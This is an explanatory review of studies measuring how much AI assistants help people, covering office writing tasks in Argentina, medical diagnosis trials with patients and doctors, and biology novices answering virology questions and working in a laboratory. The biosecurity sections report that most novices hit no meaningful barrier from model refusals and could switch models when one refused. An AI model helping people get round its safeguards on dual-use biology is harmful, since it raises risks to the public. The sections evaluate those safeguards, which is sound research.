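Support agents at one company, or consultants at one firm, have passed a similar hiring process, so comparing them shows little about people with very different schooling. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, therefore recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina. The less educated group had finished secondary school but had completed less than half of any further course. The more educated group had completed more than half of a university or other post-secondary course, and most had finished one.

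Participants had to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. The task was to work out the cause from a short report containing text, a figure and a table, and propose a solution. About half of the participants, chosen at random, had an assistant running on GPT-4.1 that already had the report. Two thirds of the score was for content and one third for writing. An AI model graded the answers, and two students who marked a tenth of them by hand gave very similar scores.

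The researchers measured results in standard deviations of the less educated group's scores without AI. AI raised the less educated group's score by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.834. This reduced the gap between the groups by about three quarters, from 0.548 to 0.139. The difference between the two groups' gains was statistically significant, but the remaining gap was not. Less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it.

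AI helped people find the cause of the problem as well as write better. The share who found it rose from 50% to 84% in the less educated group and from 65% to 88% in the more educated group. The less educated group didn't gain more in speed. It saved about a minute and the more educated group about a minute and a half, a difference that could be chance.

Participants then answered questions about the problem without the assistant. Less educated people who had used AI scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than less educated people who had not, so they seem to have understood a little of what the assistant wrote. They still scored 0.200 standard deviations lower than more educated people who had used it. AI narrowed the gap between the two education groups much more clearly in the work they produced with it than in what they could do afterwards on their own.

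Both groups sent the assistant about three messages, but more educated people gave it more detailed instructions on how to reason through the problem. Less educated people were more likely to paste its answer in full (70% did, against 60% of the more educated). Cruces and colleagues think such differences may explain part of the remaining gap. Participants chose how to use the tool, so separating skill at prompting from skill at using the answer would require an experiment that held the prompts fixed.

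### When AI levels skill

Together, these studies suggest that AI narrows differences in skill when people can use its output with little or no change. Someone who would score s alone but copies an answer worth m gains m − s, and everyone who copies that answer ends up with the same score. If the answer is worth 70 out of 100, a person who would have scored 40 gains 30 points, a person who would have scored 65 gains 5, and a person who would have scored 80 loses 10.

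The Argentine task came close to this. The assistant had all the information it needed, and 64% of its users pasted in its full text. Support work was less extreme, since agents followed only 38% of suggestions on average, but the weakest agents still gained most and the quality of the best agents' work slipped. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a similar result from law school exams, where AI helped the weakest students enormously but the strongest did worse with it. METR's experienced programmers also fit this pattern, because AI slowed them more on the kinds of work they knew best.

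Copying is harmful when the model is wrong and the person would have been right. That happened to some of the consultants who worked on the brand case. They had the knowledge to solve it, but access to GPT-4 apparently led them to check less.

When the user has to judge the output, the advantage can shift to people already good at the work. The Kenyan owners had no answer they could just hand in, and nobody could tell them right away whether they had chosen well. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, note that less experienced workers may know too little about a subject to find and correct a model's errors quickly. These workers may also keep using the tool when it isn't helping, because their alternatives are worse. Cruces and colleagues list other cases in which stronger users gained more, including a university debating competition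 and a study of more than 160,000 software developers. Debaters need more than a good starting text because they have to use the argument against an opponent who answers back.

The evidence of levelling among the consultants is weak, though it is often cited. Cruces and colleagues quote figures showing that, on the shoe tasks, consultants who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier exercise improved by about 43% with AI, and those in the top half by 17%. This compares AI users with their own earlier scores. Some people land in the bottom half because they had a bad day, and they would tend to improve on the next task even without AI, while some in the top half were lucky and would tend to slip. A fairer test would compare each half with similar scorers without AI, as Cruces and colleagues did with their two education groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared agents with and without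 the tool, and found no strong evidence that weak agents had merely recovered from a bad spell.

The studies also measured skill differently. They used several months' work records for the support agents, a score on one exercise for the consultants, and schooling for the Argentines. For the Kenyan owners, the measure was how well the business was already doing, which may depend on money and location as well as judgement. The studies also used different AI models and outcome measures. It is plausible that the Kenyan results differ from the others because the owners had to judge the advice they received, but none of these experiments changed that factor alone.

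### Why newer models could change these results

Newer models have overtaken all the ones used in these studies. The support agents' tool was based on GPT-3, the consultants and Kenyan owners had GPT-4, and the Argentines had GPT-4.1. A study's publication date can be misleading about the age of its model. The consultants' study appeared in a journal in March 2026, almost three years after the release of the GPT-4 version it tested.

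A better model could help people who gained nothing before. The support tool learned largely from the company's best agents, so it had little to offer them. A model with more expertise than those agents might raise their output too. A better model could also improve people's work on tasks where AI used to make it worse. Dell'Acqua and colleagues stress that a new model may be able to do tasks the last one could not. If a newer model picked out the crucial details in the interview notes, consultants who copied its answer to the brand case would be right.

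The effect of a better model on the Kenyan owners is harder to predict. The model would probably suggest fewer bad ideas, so poor judgement would do less harm. But its advice would still depend on what owners told it about their customers, costs and competitors, and weaker owners might leave out the facts that matter.

Better models can also make the gap between users look smaller than it is. In Argentina, 13% of less educated people and 21% of more educated people already scored at least 9.75 out of 10 with AI. If nearly everyone got full marks with a stronger model, the gap on that task would disappear, but a harder task might still reveal one.

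The comparison with people who have no AI is also changing. When the support tool arrived in 2020, agents without it had no widely available chatbot to use instead. In the Argentine experiment, most people in both education groups had used AI before. About 13% of the control group appear to have used it during the task against instructions, which would make the measured benefit of AI somewhat too small.

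## Patients and doctors using chatbots for diagnosis

An AI model often diagnoses a written medical case better on its own than people do when they consult it. Trials of diagnosis can help explain why, because researchers can compare the details of the case, what the user told the model, what the model suggested and the user's final answer. In a large trial, members of the public were worse at identifying a condition with a chatbot than without one. Doctors have done better, but they have usually scored below the model alone, as novices have in biology.

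### The Oxford trial

Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford released *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* in 2025 and published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK and used ten medical scenarios written by doctors. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes two of them, a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who constantly feels out of breath. Participants had to say what condition might be responsible and what to do about it, with options ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance.

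The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any other resource. Most of the control group used a search engine, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%, according to the news release in Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, respectively. The control group identified a relevant condition in 47% of cases, according to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, and did about as well as the chatbot users at choosing an action. Uplift was therefore negative by at least 12 percentage points for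 identifying a condition and close to zero for choosing an action.

Alone, the models beat the control group by about 48 points at identifying conditions but only about 13 at choosing actions. They also ranked differently on the two measures. The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* gives Llama 3 the highest score for conditions (99.2%) and the lowest for actions (48.8%), while GPT-4o scored 94.7% and 64.7%.

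### Where the correct diagnoses were lost

In the chat logs, the models named at least one correct condition in 65% to 73% of cases, heise reports, which is 22 to 30 points below their average score when tested alone. The participants' final answers scored at least another 30 points lower, so more correct diagnoses were lost after the model had mentioned them than before.

The first loss came partly from what people typed. In a subset of 30 conversations that the researchers read, participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information. One person left out where the pain was, and Command R+ missed the gallstones. Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher, told Science News that people tend to give information a little at a time.

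Part of the problem came from the models. They sometimes produced misleading or incorrect information, and small changes in wording could change their advice. Two participants described the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, and both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised urgent care. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room. Following that advice could have been fatal. Mahdi said nobody knows why the wording made so much difference.

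The second loss happened when people chose among the model's suggestions. According to The Decoder, the models offered 2.2 possible diagnoses on average and users took up about 1.33 of them, of which only about a third were correct. By a rough calculation, the users' own judgement added little. If a typical conversation contained 2.2 suggestions and about 0.7 correct ones, a person picking at random would also be right about a third of the time. *Bot-ched advice* (Blackburn, 2025) describes conversations in which the right diagnosis came up but the user no longer considered it a real possibility by the end.

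The size of the first loss depends on what counts as the model working "alone". Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise that the comparison is somewhat misleading because people experienced with LLMs probably wrote the queries for the model-only test. Someone always decides how to present a case to a model, so the 94.9% is better understood as the result of a model and a careful researcher who passes on the full scenario.

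The participants were also acting from a script, and people who are ill might describe their symptoms differently. They used the models through a plain interface, without the background instructions that commercial chatbots have. The models were among the best available in late 2024, but none was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Bean and colleagues expect that a medical chatbot for the public would need to ask users for missing information. A newer model that did this well could reduce the first loss, but users would still have to recognise the right answer.

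### Why simulated patients did not predict the results

Developers often test medical chatbots on patients simulated by other language models. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated users behaved differently from real users and got better results. Exam scores also predicted real users' results poorly. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the models did better on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, than people did with the models' help. Benchmark scores above 80% sometimes corresponded to user scores below 20%.

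One reason is that real people often left out relevant details, unlike the simulated patients normally used in such tests, as Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* reports. A language model playing a patient also has medical knowledge that most patients lack. It is probably better at identifying which symptoms matter and which suggestion fits them, so it may avoid both losses seen in the human trial.

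*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) lists other faults in simulated patients: invented facts, inconsistent characters, unrealistic behaviour and inaccurate clinical details. Some researchers now deliberately build simulated patients that communicate badly, and human evaluators rated those in *VeriSim* (2026) 4.05 out of 5 for realism on average. But a convincing conversation is not evidence that real users would reach the same final answers. Adding noise to what a patient tells the model also addresses only the first loss. To validate a simulated user for uplift studies, researchers would have to give people the same task and check that the scores match.

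### Doctors with ordinary access to a chatbot

Doctors should be better than the public at both steps, since they know which details matter and can judge a diagnosis. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US doctors, about half of them still in specialist training, an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All the doctors could use their normal resources, and a random half also had GPT-4. Graders who did not know which doctors had GPT-4 scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

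Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 points with an interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. All 22 surviving transcripts from the GPT-4 group show doctors using the tool. Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting partly explains why these doctors scored lower than GPT-4 alone. They had refined their own prompt over several attempts and pasted in each case along with the questions, which most doctors would not have done.

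That explanation remains untested. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial did not measure why the model's advantage disappeared. Doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. Those who used the chatbot more than once a month gained an estimated 5 points and the others lost half a point, but the intervals overlap so much that this is little evidence that practice helps.

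Ordinary access does sometimes help. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that in another trial, of 92 doctors, GPT-4 raised scores on patient management decisions by 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). With GPT-4, doctors also spent about two minutes longer on each case.

### Trained doctors in Pakistan

Qazi, Ali and colleagues studied doctors who had first been trained to use large language models. Their trial ran from December 2024 to May 2025, and its results appeared in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* and later in *Nature Health*. The trial's registry entry, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar et al., 2025), required at least 10 hours of training on using ChatGPT, writing prompts and evaluating output. The doctors received 20 hours, according to LUMS, the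 Pakistani university that led the work.

The researchers then randomly gave some of the doctors GPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Among the 58 who finished, those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average and the others 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (interval 22.8 to 32.2), and the two groups took about the same time. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors using it. But the doctors did better than the model in 31% of cases, which LUMS attributes to warning signs and context that the model seems to have missed.

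Both groups in the Pakistani trial had the training, and the trial randomised access to GPT-4o. The 27.5 points therefore measure how much the model helped trained doctors. Comparing them with the 2 points in the American trial does not show that the training caused the difference, because the Pakistani trial did not test how much training helps doctors use the model.

Training can't account for the whole difference between the two trials' results. The Pakistani doctors also had a newer model and 75 minutes instead of 60. More importantly, their control group scored 42.6%, against 74% in the United States, so they had far more room to improve. Even if the American doctors had matched GPT-4's 92%, they would have gained only 18 points.

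### Changing the procedure instead of the doctor

Another approach is to design the tool so that using it takes less skill. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), reused the American trial's cases and scoring with 70 other doctors. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case itself, compare its view with the doctor's, and comment on any disagreements. At the start of each session, a facilitator showed the doctors how to paste the entire case into the model (described in the earlier version, *From Tool to Teammate*, 2025). This largely removed the problem of users leaving out details.

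Doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answer before consulting the model scored 82%. The second group scored 75% before seeing any AI output, and this was the baseline. The study had no separate control group, so some of the second group's improvement could come from taking a second look at the case.

The order also affected the model. Its instructions were to analyse the case independently, but its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when the doctor's answer was already in the conversation, compared with 3% when the model went first. A doctor who shares a wrong diagnosis before the model answers may therefore get the same diagnosis back and take it for an independent second opinion.

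In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5 helped doctors diagnose complex cases, without having them prompt it. The 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, could give up to three diagnoses. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answer. Their final answers included the correct diagnosis in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% in the control group and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

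Participants in this trial had no opportunity to write a bad prompt or leave out a symptom, yet about half of the model's advantage was still lost. In 178 responses, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, and doctors corrected only 85 of these. The control group had no other resources to consult, so the 20-point gain may be larger than it would be against a control group using a search engine.

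These trials used different cases and scores, but each can be put on a common scale by asking how much of the model's advantage over unaided people reached the users' answers:

share kept = (score with AI − score without AI) ÷ (score of AI alone − score without AI)

| Trial | Users | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues (conditions) | UK public | 47% | under 34.5% | 94.9% | below −26% |
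| Goh and colleagues | US doctors | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Qazi and colleagues | Trained doctors in Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% | 71% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | US doctors | 75% | 85% | 87–90% | 67–83% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | US doctors | 75% | 82% | 87–90% | 47–58% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Mostly kidney specialists | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

The shares are rough estimates, especially where the model was only slightly better than the doctors. In the first American trial, the interval for the effect of access is wide enough that the share could be about half. Everett and colleagues give slightly different figures for the model working alone in different parts of their paper.

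### Doctors with 2026 models

Better models have not removed the gap between doctors using AI and AI working alone. A later version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) adds an April 2026 trial in which 101 generalist doctors wrote management plans for cases that would normally go to a specialist. Each doctor handled two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. AI improved the plans modestly, but the doctors still scored below many AI systems working alone.

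Some doctors did not use the AI. Those who did sent it 1.8 messages per case on average, and sending more messages was not associated with better scores. They often left good suggestions out of their plans. If they had included everything GPT-5.4 recommended to them, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they submitted and the model's own answers. Some omissions may have been deliberate, since the scoring rewarded complete plans but doctors may not have thought it was their job to write down every piece of counselling or follow-up.

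However, accepting more advice is not always safe. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone and then see an AI answer with cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the doctor was wrong and the AI right, doctors switched in 77% of cases if they thought a citation supported the AI's answer, and in 34% if they didn't. When the doctor was right and the AI wrong, doctors kept their own answer in only 35% of cases if they thought a citation supported the AI's answer, compared with 92% if they didn't. Those last two figures are based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not randomise the citations.

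### Separating skill with AI from skill in medicine

The trials with doctors show that neither knowing the field nor prompting better is enough to make full use of a model's ability. The kidney specialists rejected or overlooked many correct answers that they were given without having to ask. Doctors also need to judge when to believe the model, which in diagnosis depends partly on medical knowledge and so is hard to call purely a skill in using AI. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a pooled analysis, likewise found that clinicians with AI did not always beat AI alone.

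Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that people can learn this kind of judgement. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students who took a workshop on AI accepted fewer of the prompts suggested to them for a science task than a control group did, and asked more follow-up questions after vague prompts. Their advantage over the control group in judging whether the AI's answers were correct was larger when the prompts were specific.

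To measure what training adds for doctors, researchers would need four groups, made up of trained and untrained doctors with and without AI. The effect of training on uplift would then be

(trained with AI − trained without AI) − (untrained with AI − untrained without AI)

The Pakistani trial measured the first bracket. The first American trial comes close to measuring the second, but with different doctors, a different model and a much stronger control group. None of the trials described here randomised who received training, and a trial that did would need far more than 58 doctors to detect a difference between the two effects.

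## Novices answering biology questions on a computer

Most of the doctors in the diagnosis trials could solve many of the cases without AI. Zhang and colleagues instead gave difficult laboratory questions to novices in biology, and AI raised the share answered correctly from about 5% to over 17%. On some tests, novices with AI outscored experts without it. But like the doctors, the novices with AI often scored below the AI models working alone.

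### The participants and the tests

The trial had 57 participants in two groups. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered written questions over two months. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program in Python, and each usually did one long coding task. All described themselves as biology novices, but some had experience testing language models or writing prompts. People who had never used a chatbot might have gained less.

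The questions came from eight test sets:

| Test set | Kind of task | Tasks used | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Pick every correct statement about a problem in a virology experiment | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Same format, on work with human pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Same format, on common laboratory techniques | 40 | 1.5 hours |
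| LAB-Bench | Multiple choice, on practical research skills | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Short answers at the limits of expert knowledge | 18 | 4 hours |
| World Class Biology | Short answers, with up to five parts | 20 | 6 hours |
| ABC-Bench | Coding tasks | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | One design problem in six parts | 1 | 13 hours |

The AI group could use as many models as they liked, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 was added halfway through. Once an hour, they could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. The control group could use the internet but had to avoid the AI summaries in Google's search results.

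The researchers randomised only the people who did the coding tasks. The ten who answered written questions alternated between tasks with and without AI. This compares people with themselves, which removes differences in ability, but they always knew when they were working without AI. After each of those tasks, the researchers invited them to describe on a form where an AI might have helped. They were paid by the hour with no bonus for good answers, so some may have tried less hard on the tasks without AI.

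The design also provides little information about which novices gain most. The two groups did different tasks, so comparing them would mix the effects of background and task. Only ten people supplied the written answers, so the results generalize better to similar questions than to other novices.

### What the figure of 4.16 measures

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than the control group, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer instead of the share of right answers:

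odds ratio = [p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [q ÷ (1 − q)]

Here p is the share correct with AI and q is the share correct without it. If q is 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 puts p at about 18%, and the ends of the interval put it at about 12% and 27%. A score of 18% is 3.6 times the control group's accuracy, or 13 more right answers per 100 questions. If q were 50%, the same odds ratio would put p at 81%, which is only 1.6 times the control group's accuracy but 31 more right answers per 100. "Four times as accurate" is therefore roughly true here only because the control group scored so low.

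Strict scoring helps explain why the control group did so badly. On the virology, pathogen and molecular biology tests, people had to pick every correct statement from a list, and a single mistake made the whole answer wrong. If a question has five statements and a person judges each one independently, being right 55% of the time on each gives a fully correct answer 5% of the time. Being right 70% of the time on each gives a fully correct answer 17% of the time, so a moderate improvement on each statement can more than triple the score.

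The AI group's gain still appears when answers get credit for being nearly right. The researchers counted how many additions or removals it would take to correct each answer, and the AI group's answers needed fewer in all three tests, at every point the researchers checked.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found an effect of similar size on another written task. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for a difficult virology experiment with AI than with the internet alone. Here too, the ratio by itself doesn't show how many more people succeeded.

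### Novices with AI against experts without it

Four of the test sets had scores from experts who could use any resource except AI and their colleagues. Novices with AI outscored these experts on three of the four. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. On the pathogen test, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, while experts scored 31.0%. The exception was the molecular biology test, where experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%.

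However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to 90. The results show that a novice with AI and plenty of time can beat an expert's fairly quick answer. An expert with 90 minutes might have done better, and one who also had the same AI would probably have done better still.

In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave the three coding tasks to experts with a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent experience, who had the same limit of five hours per task as the novices. On a task about designing DNA fragments, the experts averaged 33%, while novices averaged 16.7% without AI and 77.8% with it. On a task about the screening of DNA orders, the experts averaged 22%, and the novices scored zero with or without AI. Only about 15 novices did each task, so the exact scores are uncertain.

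Liu and colleagues suggest that the two tasks might differ because fragment design relies on widely published methods, while the screening task has no published method and requires a new idea. A novice who can't supply that idea depends on the model for it. When Liu and colleagues tested AI models working alone, the models also did worst on the screening task.

### A long task on which AI did not help

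AI gave novices no measurable uplift on the longest task, Long-Form Virology. They averaged 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Novices with AI did better on one of the task's six parts and worse on three.

The likely reason is that everyone started with the published paper describing the method they needed. Zhang and colleagues think this made the task one of reading rather than finding information, which left less for AI to do. One member of the control group wrote that an AI would have saved time but seemed less necessary than on tasks that required finding a lot of information. Without the paper, the control group would probably have scored lower, and the same models might have shown a large uplift.

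The instructions for human participants mistakenly left out a section worth three of the ten marking criteria for the task's final part, so the researchers marked people on the other seven. This affected both groups of novices, so neither group's scores are strictly comparable with those of the models working alone.

### Why novices often scored below the model alone

On the molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3% and AI alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 42.2% and 60.5%. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3, one of the models available to the novices, scored 43.8% on the full virology test. The novices with AI scored 27.7%, but they answered only 60 of the test's questions, so the comparison is approximate. By the measure used earlier for doctors, they kept about 58% of o3's advantage over people without AI.

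A novice who pasted each question into o3 and copied its answer should have scored close to 44%. Many did something similar at least some of the time. In notes about their work, 80.5% of participants with AI mentioned asking a model directly for an answer, and 93.5% mentioned using one for research. But 83.1% also described checking the models' output, and about half were unsure which model to believe when answers differed.

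When a model is much more accurate than a novice, checking its answers can lower the novice's score. The novice may reject a correct answer because it looks odd, or change one statement in a list and lose credit for the whole question. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Participants were not assigned to defer, so other differences between them might explain this, but the result suggests that some novices scored lower partly because they trusted AI too little.

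Experiments on other tasks have found the same tendency. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), AI raised workers' accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though they gave its advice only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The paper also shows mathematically that a person who weighed the evidence perfectly would do at least as well as the AI, and better only if they knew something the AI didn't. Novices in biology seldom do, so using the AI perfectly would often mean only matching its performance.

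Deferring to a model helps only when the model is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but did not significantly raise it on questions the model got wrong. On the latter, people who saw the model's answers adopted a wrong one more often than not.

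The gap did not appear on every test. On the pathogen test, novices with AI scored 41.3%, while the models alone averaged 41.1%. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI scored 27.8%, above both the models' average of 10.7% and the best model's 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this to suggest that working back and forth with AI is especially useful on open-ended questions. The evidence is weak, because the trial used only 18 questions from that exam and the lead over the best model is about one right answer. The researchers also stopped collecting data for the exam early because a few participants had found some of its questions online.

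Models have improved a lot since the trial. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that helped run it, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Working alone, the model scored 52.0% on the virology test, 56.2% on molecular biology and 64.7% on pathogens, between 23 and 31 points above the novices who had used 2025 models. Better models would probably raise novices' scores too, but by less than the models' own improvement if people keep only part of the models' advantage. If they again kept 58% of it, novices using this version would score about 32% on the virology test. Some questions may also stop being useful for measuring further progress. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tasks are no longer informative and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones.

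### What refusals did

Some of the questions covered dual-use biology, which is knowledge that can serve both legitimate research and weapons work. Models sometimes refuse to answer such questions, but Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Scale AI, which led the study, summarises this as nearly 90% "indicating no meaningful barriers".

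That summary is stronger than the evidence supports. The figure counts people who did not mention a struggle with refusals in their notes, and the suggested topics for those notes did not directly cover refusals. An AI model did the counting. The questions may also have prompted fewer refusals than a real attempt at misuse would. SecureBio, for example, deliberately left overtly hazardous material out of its virology test. The result does suggest that safeguards seldom hindered people in answering these questions, and anyone refused by one model could ask another.

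When a model is tested alone, no other model can take over if it refuses. Two of the four models that the researchers tried on Long-Form Virology refused most or all of the task, and each refusal scored zero. In later tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every attempt at the DNA-screening task, while several other models refused few or none. An AI-alone result that counts refusals as failures can therefore underestimate what a person with several models could achieve.

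Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but misleading answers might deter people better than refusals, because a refusal is easy to recognise and work around. The trial did not compare the two. Such answers would also mislead legitimate researchers who asked the same questions.

### Confidence and accuracy

AI made novices more accurate, and those who had it reported higher confidence at every checkpoint. Both they and the control group overestimated how well they were doing. When people said they were 100% sure, the AI group averaged about 45% accuracy and the control group about 35%.

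The AI group's confidence was therefore a somewhat better guide to its accuracy, though still a poor one. Novices who felt certain after using AI were wrong more often than right. On a test, a wrong answer only loses a mark, but someone relying on it for real work would have no answer key to check it against.

Participants using AI rated the tasks as less difficult, but they expressed frustration more often in their notes. Zhang and colleagues think long or confusing AI answers may explain the frustration.

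### How time and a choice of models may raise uplift

Participants recorded their best answer every 30 minutes. On most of the test sets, the AI group's scores rose as they worked, while the control group's hardly changed. A trial that stopped everyone after half an hour would probably have found less uplift.

Extra time helps people more when they can use it to make progress. A control participant on the pathogen test wrote that the sources were far too complex to understand. With AI, that person could have asked for a simpler explanation, tried an answer and asked what was wrong with it. Notes from participants with AI were more likely to describe correcting a major error than notes from the control group. The estimated difference was 37 percentage points, but the interval is wide, from 6 to 67.

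More time did not always mean more uplift. According to Scale AI's summary, the largest gaps were on longer, more complex tasks, but the 13-hour task had no clear gap, while the pathogen test, with a 90-minute limit, had a nearly fourfold one. People could also stop before the limit once they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint.

Access to several models can also help people notice where an answer is doubtful. One participant noticed that Claude and Gemini disagreed about a detail in a virology question and did outside research to settle it. Suppose two models are each right on 40% of questions and make their mistakes independently. At least one is then right on 64%. A person who can always recognise the right answer scores 64%, while one who picks between the models at random still scores 40%. In practice, models often make the same mistakes, so the possible gain is smaller.

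People can sometimes make good use of such a choice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering, people who saw answers from two AI systems reached 81.7% accuracy. They got slightly more than a third of the answers right alone, and an AI picked at random from the team got a little over half. Always choosing the best AI for each question would have reached only about three quarters. The participants had some relevant knowledge, which biology novices would often lack.

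Zhang and colleagues gave everyone in the AI group the same choice of models and did not randomise the time limits, so their trial can't show how much the choice of models or the time allowed added to the overall result. Novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had several models and eight weeks, but showed no clear gain. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both trials, attributes the difference in results largely to the physical skills that laboratory work demands.

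## Novices doing biology in a laboratory

The fourfold gain in accuracy that AI gave biology novices was on questions they answered on a computer, without having to keep cells alive or join pieces of DNA. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt this kind of work. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. AI may still have helped, because those who had it usually got further, but too few people finished for the trial to show this clearly.

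### Eight weeks without a teacher

Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group, and offered both groups 39 four-hour sessions.

The control group could use search engines, videos, scientific databases and online textbooks, and could read but not post on forums. The researchers blocked AI tools on the study's computers, and only four people in this group later reported using AI during the trial. The AI group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block hazardous requests, so refusals are less likely to explain a small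 effect.

The study had five tasks: handling tiny volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Growing cells, joining DNA and producing the virus made up the core sequence, which stands in for making a virus from its genetic code. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

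Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy anything or combine the tasks into one continuous project. Completing the core sequence therefore did not show that they could set up a laboratory or make a virus from start to finish.

### Success at each task

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
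| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Joining DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

The result for growing cells was not statistically significant for the full set of participants, though some summaries of the trial say it was. The P value was 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. This means that if AI made no difference, chance would give the AI group a lead at least this large about 6% of the time. The trial also used a one-sided test, which tested only for a benefit from AI. A test that allowed for harm as well would give a P value roughly twice as high.

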